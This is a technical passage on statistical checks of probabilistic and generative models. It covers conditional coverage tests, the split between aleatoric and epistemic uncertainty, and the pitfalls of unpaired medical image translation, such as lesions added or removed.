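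Difficulty should not be defined by the size of the model's error, because selecting cases by their outcome can make a faithful model look unfaithful, as in the extreme weather example. A faithful model can therefore fail a metric that groups cases by their outcome, one of several reviewed in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025).

Cases can also be grouped by which inputs are missing. In *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, Azizi (2026) tested models that combine sources such as text, images and tables. Recalibrating the intervals on cases with the same sources missing recovered up to 19.5 percentage points of coverage. Correcting each group separately requires enough cases in each one, and Azizi's method needs at least 19 for a finite 95% interval.

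Summaries over groups make faithful models look worse than they are. Braun and colleagues describe the common coverage gap metric, which averages the absolute difference between each group's coverage and the nominal level. With ten groups of 100 cases, a model with exactly 90% coverage everywhere would have an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points, and its worst group would typically show about 85% coverage. A related metric, the worst coverage found among many slices of the input space, also exaggerates the error when there are few cases. The checker should therefore compare such numbers with those of a simulated faithful model.

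### The cost of ten groups

Distinguishing 86% coverage from the nominal 90%, again with 80% power, takes nearly 500 cases, and testing groups separately takes that many in each group. Testing ten groups at the 5% level would also give a perfect model a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of failing at least once. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of groups, but each group then needs more cases.

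| Groups | Significance level per group | Cases per group | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 480 | 480 |
| 10, uncorrected | 5% | 480 | 4,800 |
| 10, corrected | 0.5% | 800 | 8,000 |
| 100, corrected | 0.05% | 1,120 | 112,000 |

The total sample is large mainly because every group needs enough cases, not because of the correction. Rare groups require the most sampling. If 5% of patients belong to a group, getting 800 of them at random means sampling about 16,000 patients, so it is usually better to recruit from that group directly. Larger errors take far fewer cases to find. About 50 cases per group are enough to tell 70% coverage from 90% in ten groups, even with the correction.

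If the checker only needs to know whether any group's coverage is off, one combined test can need fewer cases. It adds up the squared coverage errors of all ten groups, each divided by its variance, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If every group is off by 4 percentage points, in either direction, about 900 cases in total are enough. If only one group is off by that much, the combined test needs about 9,000, slightly more than the corrected separate tests.

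Sometimes a checker notices a suspicious group only after looking at the results. Testing that group on the same cases is misleading, because chance alone makes some group look bad. The checker should use half the data to look for groups and the other half to test them.

### Learning where the model fails

Instead of choosing groups, the checker can train a classifier to predict from the input alone whether the outcome will fall inside the model's region. If a 90% region has correct coverage at every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. Braun and colleagues therefore train the classifier on some cases and measure how much it improves on that constant prediction in the others.

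In the example with inputs A and B, always predicting 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. A classifier that learns the true coverages, 0.7 and 0.3, lowers this to 0.21. The improvement, 0.04, equals the average squared coverage error, 0.2². A weaker classifier that learns 0.6 and 0.4 gives an improvement of only 0.03. Apart from sampling noise, the improvement is therefore a lower bound on the average squared coverage error. A large improvement shows that the model is miscalibrated, but one near zero may only mean that the classifier learned too little.

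*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also learns the coverage at each input, but reports the shortfall and the excess separately. In the example, each is 0.1, although the signed errors average to 0. This matters in medicine, where regions that are too narrow are usually more dangerous than ones that are too wide.

A classifier of this kind checks one nominal level at a time. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, cover all levels at once for outcomes that are single numbers, building on a diagnostic that Zhao and co-authors proposed in 2021. They compute the probability integral transform of each outcome, F(y), and train a network to estimate

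r(γ; x) = probability that F(y) is at most γ, given the input x

For a faithful model, r(γ; x) equals γ at every input. The forecaster who ignores the conditions always predicts a median of 0, but on a day with μ = 2, only 2% of outcomes lie below 0, so r(0.5; x) is 0.02 instead of 0.5. Plotting r against γ for a single input shows whether the model is biased, too narrow or too wide there. Dey and colleagues also use r to correct the model's distribution. Their method was first called Cal-PIT and later LADaR.

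For whole images, a checker could replace F(y) with the TARP share f, but the result would then depend on the reference point.

Linhart and co-authors developed a version of the classifier two-sample test for a single chosen input. All these methods use other cases to predict what happens at one input, so they assume, explicitly or not, that behavior changes smoothly between inputs. They are least reliable for unusual inputs, which have few similar cases.

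### Comparing neighbouring inputs

Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, avoid training a network. Each case i has an input, its true outcome yᵢ and one draw sᵢ. For two cases i and j with similar inputs, they compute

H(i, j) = k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(sᵢ, yⱼ) − k(sⱼ, yᵢ)

where k is a kernel like those in the maximum mean discrepancy. They then average H over each case's nearest neighbours and over all cases.

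The simplest kernel, k(a, b) = ab, shows why errors don't cancel. With this kernel, H is (sᵢ − yᵢ)(sⱼ − yⱼ), the product of the errors of two neighbouring cases. Suppose the model is on average 1 too high for one kind of input and 1 too low for another. Its average error is 0, but the product for two neighbours averages 1 for both kinds. For a faithful model, the product averages 0. This kernel detects only errors in the mean, whereas the exponential kernel can detect any difference between the two distributions.

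To decide whether the average is too large, Chattejee and colleagues use the fact that the checker can sample the model repeatedly at the same input:

1. For each input, sample M + 1 draws from the model and set one aside as s.
2. Compute the statistic with s and the true outcomes.
3. Compute it M more times, with one of the other draws in place of the true outcome each time.
4. Count how many of the M values are at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1 and divide by M + 1.

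The result is a p-value. If the model is faithful, the true outcome is just another draw from it, so the false alarm rate is correct for any number of cases. With more than 19 repetitions, a test at the 5% level will detect any fixed error given enough cases. This is consistent with Shah and Peters, because the model's distribution is known here, and with the million-band example, because detection can take millions of cases.

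For images, the definition of a neighbour matters most. Two scans that look alike to a radiologist can differ in almost every pixel, so the nearest scan by pixel distance may be no more relevant than a random one. Comparing scans on a few features that plausibly affect the uncertainty, such as noise level, lesion size and slice position, is likely to work better. If neighbours are chosen poorly, the errors of unrelated inputs can cancel again and the test may miss them, but a poor choice doesn't cause false alarms.

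## Telling real ambiguity from the model's own ignorance

A model's samples can vary widely because the outcome really is uncertain or because the model has not learned to predict it. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it is the spread of the true distribution p(y|x). The second is called epistemic, and it is the gap between the model's distribution q(y|x) and p(y|x).

The border between real ambiguity and the model's ignorance depends on what counts as the input. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to a spectator but partly predictable to anyone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, a second scan can settle a question that the first left open.

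### Why one outcome per input is not enough

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. It gives a probability of 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, with a true probability of 50%. Or all of them may be clear-cut, half needing a cast and half not, and the model cannot tell them apart. With one outcome per scan, half the outcomes are "cast" in both cases, so the model's coverage and average score are the same.

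Two independent outcomes per scan can show whether the scans are ambiguous or the model is ignorant. The outcomes agree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and always if they are clear-cut. If five pairs all agree, that is fairly strong evidence that the scans are clear-cut, because ambiguous scans would produce this result only 3% of the time.

Most groups lie somewhere in between. Suppose the model gives every scan in a group the probability m, and m is right on average. If σ² is the variance of the true probabilities within the group, both outcomes are "cast" in a share m² + σ² of the pairs. The variance of a single outcome then splits into two parts:

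m(1 − m) = [m(1 − m) − σ²] + σ²

The bracketed term is the aleatoric variance and σ² is the epistemic variance. If m is 0.5 and both answers are "cast" in 35% of the pairs, σ² is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. So 40% of the total variance of 0.25 comes from the model's failure to tell the scans apart.

The two outcomes must be independent. The revised marks on the lung scans are not. They agree more than independent marks would, which would make real ambiguity look like the model's failure. Many outcomes also cannot be repeated. For example, Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome happens only once per patient.

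### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of answers to the same input. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first in view, which they call cheating. If the model already has the right probabilities, seeing one answer doesn't help it predict the other. Let q(y) be the model's probability for an answer y, and q(y|y) its probability for y after it has seen y once. Then

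V = q(y) × (q(y|y) − q(y))

V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the clear-cut ones. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, V equals the average squared error of q(y) over the inputs the model treats alike. For example, if V is at most 0.0005, the true probability of y is within 0.1 of q(y) for at least 95% of those inputs.

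They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with its actual squared error. In the harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
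| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate comes from the disagreement between its networks. It stayed at 0.014 while the actual error nearly tripled, because networks that miss the same details agree with one another. The pair predictors' estimates rose with the error, but the predictors sometimes overfitted the small dataset and gave negative variances, a problem Johnson and colleagues reduced with a penalty.

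A checker can also use pairs to test a finished model that nobody trained on pairs. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a lesion?", code the outcomes as 1 and 0 and compute

(y₁ − m)(y₂ − m)

where m is the model's probability. If the outcomes are independent, the expected value is (p − m)², the squared error of the model's probability for that input. The test of neighbouring inputs described earlier multiplies errors in the same way, but a second outcome for the same input removes the need to find good neighbours. If m comes from a sample of draws, the checker should use half the draws in each factor, so that their sampling noise does not inflate the result.

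Small errors still take many pairs to detect. For probabilities near 50%, about 45 pairs are enough to detect a typical error of 30 percentage points with 80% power, but detecting a typical error of 10 points takes about 3,900.

### Pairs of measurements

For numerical outcomes, the covariance between the two predicted outcomes also measures the model's ignorance. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that, for a model calibrated at predicting pairs, this covariance equals the variance of the true means among inputs the model treats alike. They also show that if each pair is made by copying a single outcome, the covariance gives only the total variance. In a simulation, a network trained on real pairs had a large covariance only outside the range of its training data, while the covariance of a network trained on copies peaked where the data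 were noisiest.

They then trained a model on wind-tunnel measurements of a wing at four air speeds and tested it at a lower speed. The average covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, though the standard deviation over five runs was 0.0098. In a test on drone noise, the average covariance rose by 139% when they held out two-bladed propellers and by 49% when they held out three-bladed ones, which lie between the designs in the training data. The theorem does not cover inputs unlike the training data, so a high covariance there is a useful warning but does not measure the error.

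### Higher-order calibration

Pairs give only the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stricter standard, higher-order calibration, for models that predict a whole distribution of probabilities. In every group of inputs with the same prediction, the predicted distribution must match how p(y|x) varies. Such a model should put all its weight on 50% for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the clear-cut ones.

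Checking this directly would require knowing p(y|x), so Ahdritz and colleagues use k independent labels per input and compare the predicted and observed distributions of the share of positive labels. With two possible outcomes, k labels determine the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities. Two labels are therefore enough to split the variance into real ambiguity and the model's ignorance, but not to find the shape of that distribution.

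Suppose that in one group, half the scans have a true probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7. In another, 84% of the scans have a true probability of 0.5, 8% have 0 and 8% have 1. Two labels for the same scan agree 58% of the time in both groups. Four labels per scan can distinguish the groups, because they split two against two for 26.5% of scans in the first and 31.5% in the second.

More labels also reduce the noise in each observed share, but slowly. With two outcomes and k labels, the distribution of observed shares differs from the distribution of true probabilities by at most 1/(2√k) on average, which is 0.25 for four labels and 0.05 for 100.

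*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on simulated tasks where every true probability could be computed, such as predicting whether a reviewer committee accepts a paper. With few labels per input, predictions that fitted the label shares well were still far from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew. It exists because shares based on few labels are noisy. If every true probability is 50%, for example, two labels give a share of 0, ½ or 1, so even a perfect fit to the shares is off from the true probabilities by 0.25 on average.

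Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H. They sorted images into 100 groups by an ordinary network's top label and its probability, then recorded how k human labels varied within each group. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people found easy to label, while those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly of poor quality.

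Higher-order calibration still applies only to groups of inputs. A model that ignores the input can pass by always predicting how p(y|x) varies over the whole population, although it would report large epistemic uncertainty. The number of cases needed also grows roughly as the number of possible outcomes to the power k, so for images the method is practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

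### Underfitted flow models

Underfitting can make a flow model's samples spread out in a way that looks like real ambiguity. A flow model learns a velocity field that carries random noise to outcomes, given the input. Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* that when this field is underfitted, the samples vary more on average than the true outcomes do.

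In one of their tests, the outcome is sin(10x) + sin(75x) plus noise. Neural networks tend to learn broad trends before fine detail, so if training stops early, a network captures the slow wave and misses much of the fast one. In that case, an ordinary regression network predicts a smooth curve. The average of the flow model's draws follows a similar curve, but the draws are spread over the range of the fast wave.

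Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the velocity at one input is a weighted average of the velocities at nearby inputs. Under further assumptions, the draws at x come from a mixture of the true distributions at those inputs. On average over inputs, this gives

model variance ≥ true variance + squared error of the model's mean

If smoothing halves the height of the fast wave, for example, the mean's squared error is 0.125 and the mixture adds 0.375 to the variance. If smoothing removes the wave, the squared error and the added variance are both 0.5.

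They also measured the extra variance and the squared error across several test functions and three ways of smoothing: early stopping, a penalty on rapid changes, and kernel ridge regression. The two had a correlation of 0.85, and most points lay near or above the line where they are equal. The extra variance fell with more training or data.

These underfitted models still had nearly correct average coverage. The mixture explanation may account for this, because a model that mixed the outcomes within fixed groups of inputs would be a climatological forecaster for each group, and its coverage would be right only on average. The theory doesn't guarantee this for real networks, and Sharma and colleagues present the coverage as an empirical finding.

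They compared the flow model with four other methods: a network that predicts a normal distribution, dropout (switching off random units), an ensemble, and a Bayesian neural network. All five had a similar error in the mean. The other four concentrated their draws around the smoothed mean, where a sine wave spends the least time, while the flow model put many draws near the crests and troughs. Only the flow model's coverage stayed near the nominal level. But none of the other four is designed to learn a distribution with several peaks, so the comparison does not show whether other flexible models would do as well as the flow model.

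In tests on robot control, simulated returns and cell responses to treatments, coverage on new data stayed near or above the nominal level until the models began to overfit, then fell below it. You can therefore retrain a model on more data and see whether its spread shrinks while its coverage on new cases holds. If so, part of the original spread came from the model's own ignorance. If the spread stays the same, the outcome may be ambiguous, or the network may be unable to learn the missing detail.

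### Ambiguity from the scanner and uncertainty from noise

In image reconstruction, a further split separates what the scanner cannot record from what it records with noise. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, divide the image into a part u that the forward operator records and a null-space part v. The measurement x depends only on u, so once u is known, x says nothing more about v. The variance of v then has two terms:

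variance of v given x = average variance of v given u + variance of the mean of v given u

Both averages are taken over the values of u that are plausible given x. In the earlier two-pixel image, u is the sum of the pixels and v is their difference. Suppose that among patients with a given sum, the difference has a mean of half the sum and a standard deviation of 2, and that noise leaves the sum with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the difference is then 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and a noiseless scanner would remove only the 0.25.

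This split shows which part of the real ambiguity a cleaner measurement could remove. It does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because both terms belong to the true distribution p(y|x). The model's own errors can affect either term.

Guo and colleagues train one network to estimate u from the measurement and another to sample v given u. To test the second network alone, they give it the true u for each test case. They then rank the true v among the network's draws by its overall size and by how concentrated it is in its largest value.

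On a problem with a known normal distribution, the ranks were nearly uniform. On knee MRI with 25% of the Fourier coefficients, the ambiguity at the true u stayed constant as noise increased, while the total grew. The ambiguity had to stay constant because the true u does not depend on the noise, so this result illustrates the split but does not test calibration.

The strongest test used simulated electroencephalography (EEG), in which 60 scalp electrodes record activity from 4,699 places in the brain. Guo and colleagues paired the same first network with either a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder. The averaged draws had almost the same correlation with the true activity (0.698 and 0.693). But the null-space parts of the draws, which the electrodes cannot detect, were too large for the diffusion model and too small for the autoencoder. Comparing only reconstruction quality would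 have missed these errors.

The method requires a known linear forward operator and paired data. When it is applied, the second network receives an estimate of u instead of the true value, so passing this test does not show that the complete images are calibrated.

### When the user needs to know the source

The source of the spread matters when someone can do something to reduce it.

| Source of the spread | What can reduce it |
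|---|---|
| The scanner does not record the relevant detail | a different measurement, such as the Fourier coefficients that the first scan skipped |
| Measurement noise | a repeated or longer scan |
| The model has not learned the pattern | more training cases, longer training or a larger network |

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some of a model's ignorance persists however much of the usual data it sees, yet disappears after one observation of a different kind. For example, if nobody knows whether a new scanner mirrors its images, thousands of scans of symmetric anatomy will not settle the question, but one scan with a marker on the patient's left side will.

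For a single decision with no chance to learn more, knowing the total uncertainty is enough. Suppose an unnecessary cast counts as a loss of 1 and a missing one as a loss of 3. If the probability of a fracture is 50%, the average loss per patient is 0.5 if everyone gets a cast and 1.5 if no one does, whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut. The distinction matters when a doctor can ask a colleague to read the same X-ray. For clear-cut scans, the colleague's answer reduces the average loss from 0.5 to 0. For ambiguous scans, it doesn't reduce the loss, and only new information, such as a CT scan, could help.

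The total is also less dependable when the patients change. If 80% of patients with clear-cut scans at a new hospital need a cast, the model will still give 50%, because it cannot tell which ones do. For truly ambiguous scans, 50% remains correct at any hospital where patients with the same scan have the same probability of needing a cast.

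## When inputs and true outcomes are not paired

The checks so far compare the model's draws with at least one true outcome for the same input, but sometimes nobody can record one. *Path and Bone-Contour Regularized Unpaired MRI-to-CT Translation* (2025) notes that strictly aligned MRI and CT scans are difficult to acquire, so a hospital may have MRI scans from some patients and CT scans from others. In *Learning to Match Unpaired Data with Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2025) point out that single-cell RNA sequencing destroys the cell, so a biologist cannot measure the same cell again with another method. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody sees both results for the same person.

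The checker then has only separate collections of inputs and outcomes, which, as noted earlier, do not determine which outcomes go with which inputs.

### What separate collections leave open

Suppose half of all MRI scans are of type A and half of type B, and 10% of CT scans, from other patients in the same population, show a lesion. Let a be the percentage of patients who have both a type A scan and a lesion. The totals then fix the rest of the table:

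| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | a | 50 − a | 50 |
| Type B | 10 − a | 40 + a | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Every value of a from 0 to 10 gives the same totals. The lesion rate among type A patients is a/50, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. More unpaired data would only make the totals more exact.

In general, if a share w of inputs belongs to a group and a share r of outcomes shows some feature, the rate of that feature within the group lies between

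max(0, w + r − 1)/w and min(w, r)/w

If type A made up 95% of the scans, its lesion rate would lie between 5.3% and 10.5%. If it made up 5%, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the bounds are widest for rare inputs. The same bounds apply to drug trials. If 60% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones do, the share of patients who recover only because of the drug could be between 10% and 50%.

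Information that appears in both collections, such as the patient's age, can narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients are old, and 18% of old patients have lesions but only 2% of young ones do. Suppose also that type A makes up 90% of the scans of old patients and 10% of the scans of young ones. The overall totals are the same as before, but applying the formula within each age group raises the lower bound on the lesion rate for type A from 0 to 8%.

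### Pooling one draw per input

One test that needs no pairs is to sample one outcome from the model for each input, pool these samples, and compare the pool with the collection of true outcomes. A model with the correct p(y|x) passes because averaging p(y|x) over all inputs gives the overall distribution of outcomes. Drawing only one sample per input is safer because several samples for the same input would resemble each other and add less information than independent samples would.

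For single numbers, Baattrup and colleagues compare two histograms with

χ² = Σ (model's count − true count)² / true count

They used 50 bins, so they expect a faithful model to score about 49. The table gives the scores for their problem where the input is the square of the outcome plus noise.

| Model | χ² |
|---|---|
| Regression | 434,000 |
| One-peaked Gaussian | 5,400 |
| Mixture of two peaks | 61 |
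| Normalizing flow | 53 |
| Average of the flow's draws | 182,000 |

In their data, both histograms come from the same cases. With separate collections of equal size, chance affects the two counts independently, so even a faithful model would score about 98. Dividing by the sum of the two counts brings the expected score back to 49. For images, the checker can compare the two collections using the maximum mean discrepancy or a classifier.

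When inputs are ambiguous, single best guesses fail this test because, by the law of total variance, they vary less than the outcomes. In the simulated weather example, the best guess each day is the expected value μ. These guesses have a pooled variance of 1, compared with 2 for the outcomes. Outcomes fall beyond ±3 on 3.4% of days, but the guesses do so on only 0.3%.

Passing the test is weak evidence, because a model can assign the right outcomes to the wrong inputs. A forecaster who always predicts a normal distribution around −μ instead of μ produces exactly the right pooled distribution, but its 90% intervals contain the outcome on only 54% of days. The forecaster who ignores the conditions also passes, as does a model that always returns −1 for half of the inputs and +1 for the rest when both outcomes are equally likely at every input. The test can therefore miss complete mode collapse,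 as the pooled label counts for street scenes can. Baattrup and colleagues observe that penalizing a mismatched pool during training has the same weakness.

The bounds cannot detect these models either, because any model whose pool matches the true outcomes has the same totals as the real table and so satisfies the bounds automatically. The bounds do show how wrong such a model could still be.

### Cycle consistency

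Training a model on unpaired data requires an assumption about which outcomes go with which inputs. CycleGAN, a widely used image translation method, trains one network to turn MRI scans into CT scans and another to do the reverse. It trains each network to produce outputs that match the pool of real scans, and also penalises any difference between a scan and its round-trip version. This penalty favours translations that pair each MRI scan with exactly one CT scan.

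Many wrong translations are also one-to-one. Suppose healthy and diseased scans are equally common in both collections. A translator that turns every healthy scan into a diseased one, and every diseased scan into a healthy one, matches the pool, and a second network can undo the swap perfectly. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) makes the general point that a reversible translation may not keep the content of a particular input. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which methods that only match distributions turn a handwritten 7 into a rotated image of a different digit.

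The one-to-one assumption also prevents CycleGAN from representing real ambiguity. If one MRI scan could correspond to several CT scans, CycleGAN returns the same one every time.

### Lesions that translators add or remove

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed what can happen when the two collections come from different populations. They translated synthetic brain MRI scans from one type (Flair) to another (T1). Half of the input scans always had tumours, but the share of target scans with tumours ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained a separate CycleGAN for each share and then used a classifier to detect tumours in 300 translated test scans.

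The classifier found more tumours in the translations when the target set contained more. Translators trained on healthy targets removed tumours, and those trained on diseased targets added them. A translator has to do this to match a target set whose tumour rate differs from that of the inputs. If 80% of the target scans have tumours but only 50% of the inputs do, for example, it must add a tumour to at least 30% of all scans, which is 60% of the healthy ones. A pooled test against the same target scans would therefore favour the translators that changed the diagnosis.

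The classifier was right on only 80% of the test scans, so its label for any one translation is uncertain, but the trend across the models is clear. Models trained on paired scans changed the apparent diagnosis much less. Cohen and colleagues also note that a network can hide the information it needs to reconstruct the original scan in the translated image. The round-trip penalty may then stay low even if a tumour has disappeared.

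The problem also occurs outside medicine and in newer methods. *StegoGAN* (2024) gives the example of translating satellite photos into maps, which contain place names that the photos lack. Li, Tan and Tan (2026) report in *Bridging Day and Night* that existing methods for turning day scenes into night scenes still invent traffic signs and vehicles. They train part of their system to label the objects in a scene so that it can detect and suppress invented objects in the background.

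*PRISM* (Yoshai and Shaked, 2026) uses a learned gate to control which features a translator preserves. The gate starts from each feature's distance to the target images and lets distant features change. A tumour of a kind rare in the target set would be distant, so this rule alone could let the translator remove it. Users can override the gate in a chosen region with text or a detector, which adds information that the unpaired collections lack.

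### Choosing the most predictable pairing

A coupling is a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that matches the separate collections of each. Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Learning from Totally Unpaired Data via Minimum Conditional Entropy Coupling*, choose the coupling in which the input leaves the least uncertainty about the outcome. In their example, 55% of mobile devices run operating system A, 95% use 5G and 52% have a certain bug, according to separate surveys. One of the best couplings assigns the bug to exactly the devices that run A and use 5G, which leaves no uncertainty about which devices have it.

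The method can go wrong when the outcome is really uncertain. Suppose type A makes up 60% of the scans and 10% of patients have a lesion. Putting all lesions in type A leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and putting them all in type B leaves 0.32 bits. The method chooses the option with less uncertainty, so it assigns every lesion to type B only because type B is rarer. If the types were equally common, the two choices would tie. Li, Chen and Asoodeh found that on real datasets their predictor can do worse than one that uses only the overall frequencies of the outcomes, unless the true uncertainty is small.

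The minimum is still useful as a lower limit on log loss. No predictor that sees only the scan type can average below 0.32 bits, whatever the true pairing, and a team can calculate this before paying for paired scans. For whole images the limit is usually zero, because nearly every image is different and some coupling assigns each one a single outcome.

Bounoua and colleagues extend this idea to continuous data such as images and gene measurements. Two diffusion models, one for each direction, train each other to make the pairing more predictable while staying close to the two collections. If the models were unlimited in flexibility, the best solution would give every input exactly one outcome. The method avoids this because the models have limited capacity and the match to the collections is enforced only approximately. The spread of the samples depends partly on these design choices, so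 it cannot be used to judge how ambiguous the inputs are.

### Weak coupling

Bao and colleagues assume instead that a degraded image and a clean one look alike once enough noise is added. They add noise to a degraded image, then remove it with a diffusion model trained on clean images. This gives each degraded image an artificial clean partner, and these pairs can be used to train a conditional model.

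The assumption is exact if the degradation is white Gaussian noise of known strength and the method adds no further noise. For other degradations, extra noise makes the two kinds of image more alike but also destroys information about the clean image. Suppose a clean pixel value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the scanner adds noise of variance 0.5. The true posterior then has variance 0.33. If the method adds noise of variance 1.5, the clean values it pairs with a given degraded value have variance 0.83, so a model that reproduced these pairs would be strongly underconfident.

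### Using several populations

Two or more groups of patients can sometimes settle what one group leaves open. Suppose 30% of scans at one hospital are of type A and 7% of its patients have lesions, while the figures at another are 70% and 13%. If each scan type has the same lesion rate at both hospitals, the two unknown rates satisfy

0.3 × (rate for A) + 0.7 × (rate for B) = 7%
0.7 × (rate for A) + 0.3 × (rate for B) = 13%

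The solution is 17.5% for type A and 2.5% for type B. The assumption can fail if, for example, one hospital receives more serious cases, and we cannot detect this from the two collections.

*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) uses a related idea for images. It trains one translator to match two or more pairs of distributions at once, which rules out many swaps that would match a single pair. The theory assumes the true translation is one-to-one, so it does not cover ambiguous inputs.

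The shape of the distributions can also help. Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, study two types of data that mix some shared quantities with others specific to each type. They prove that matching distributions can recover the shared quantities if, among other conditions, these are independent and have distinct, asymmetric distributions. If the shared quantities follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, rotating them leaves the distribution unchanged but matches each input to the wrong counterpart. The method often performed poorly on real data, which they suspect did not meet the conditions. With a few known pairs, much milder conditions are enough.

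### Uncertainty maps checked against errors

Some unpaired translation models also predict how uncertain each pixel is. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021), in *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, train CycleGAN to predict the size of its round-trip error at every pixel. If the forward network removes a tumour and the return network restores it, the round-trip error is small, so the predicted uncertainty there may be low even though the translated image is missing the tumour.

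*Unsupervised Joint Image Transfer and Uncertainty Quantification Using Patch Invariant Networks* (Angermann, Haltmeier and Siyal, 2022) avoids the round trip of translating an image and then translating it back. Its network should give the same result whether it translates a crop of the image or crops the translated image, and it learns to predict where the two results will differ. This measures the network's consistency with itself, so it would not reveal a mistake that appears in both results.

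Both methods were trained without pairs but tested on datasets that have them. Angermann and colleagues computed the correlation between each image's average uncertainty and its average error:

| Task | Angermann and colleagues | Upadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| T1 to T2 brain MRI | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Undersampled to full knee MRI | 0.72 | 0.45 |

These correlations show that the maps help to identify poor translations, but not that the predicted spread is right, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave the correlations unchanged. Measuring coverage on the same paired scans would have tested the spread. Angermann and colleagues also translated MRI into CT with scans from two unrelated datasets, where they could only judge the results by eye.

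Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, tested whether a model's uncertainty reveals inputs unlike its training data. When they gave CT scans and photographs of faces to a model that translates brain MRI scans, its epistemic uncertainty rose in most cases. This result provides little evidence about the spread for ordinary patients, because recognising that a face is not an MRI scan is much easier than judging how many T2 scans fit a given T1 scan.

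### Coverage guarantees without labelled cases

Conformal calibration adjusts a model's prediction sets using cases with known outcomes. Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, replace those outcomes with the model's own predictions. With a 95% target, the sets then contain the predicted class at least 95% of the time. If the predictions are wrong in a share β of cases, the sets contain the true class at least 95% − β of the time.

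In Flechsig and Pilz's example, a model predicts people's sex and whether they are overweight from height and weight, with an accuracy of 88.7%. The sets contained the true class for 86.8% of people, compared with 95.1% when known outcomes were used for the adjustment. The 86.8% is slightly worse than returning the model's best guess. The adjusted rule includes a class only if the model gives it a probability of at least 57.5%, so no set can hold more than one class and some are empty. The guarantee also requires the error rate β, which they estimated from 1,000 cases with known outcomes.

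*Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (Mazuelas, 2025) gets much closer to the target by reusing the labelled training data. The method gives each unlabelled case a weight for every possible class, chosen so that the weighted cases match the training set as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, coverage was usually within two percentage points of the 90% target with a few thousand unlabelled cases. The method needs fewer labels but still depends on paired inputs and labels. Mazuelas cites an earlier proof that adjusting with unlabelled data alone gives sets that are either uninformative or unreliable.

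### How many pairs to collect

With only unpaired data, a checker can run the pooled test and report bounds on the quantities that matter, such as the lesion rate for each scan type. Learning more requires some pairs, which could come from a few patients who agree to both scans or from a phantom, an object of known composition scanned on both machines. A phantom shows whether a translator adds or removes structures, but not how often patients with a given scan have a lesion.

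In the example with two equally common scan types, the bounds already place the lesion rate for type A within ten percentage points of 10%. About 35 randomly chosen type A patients with both scans would give roughly the same margin, so a smaller random sample adds little. Recruiting patients because they have a lesion is far more efficient. If s is the share of lesion patients whose MRI scan is of type A, Bayes' rule gives

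lesion rate for type A = s × 10% / 50% = 0.2s

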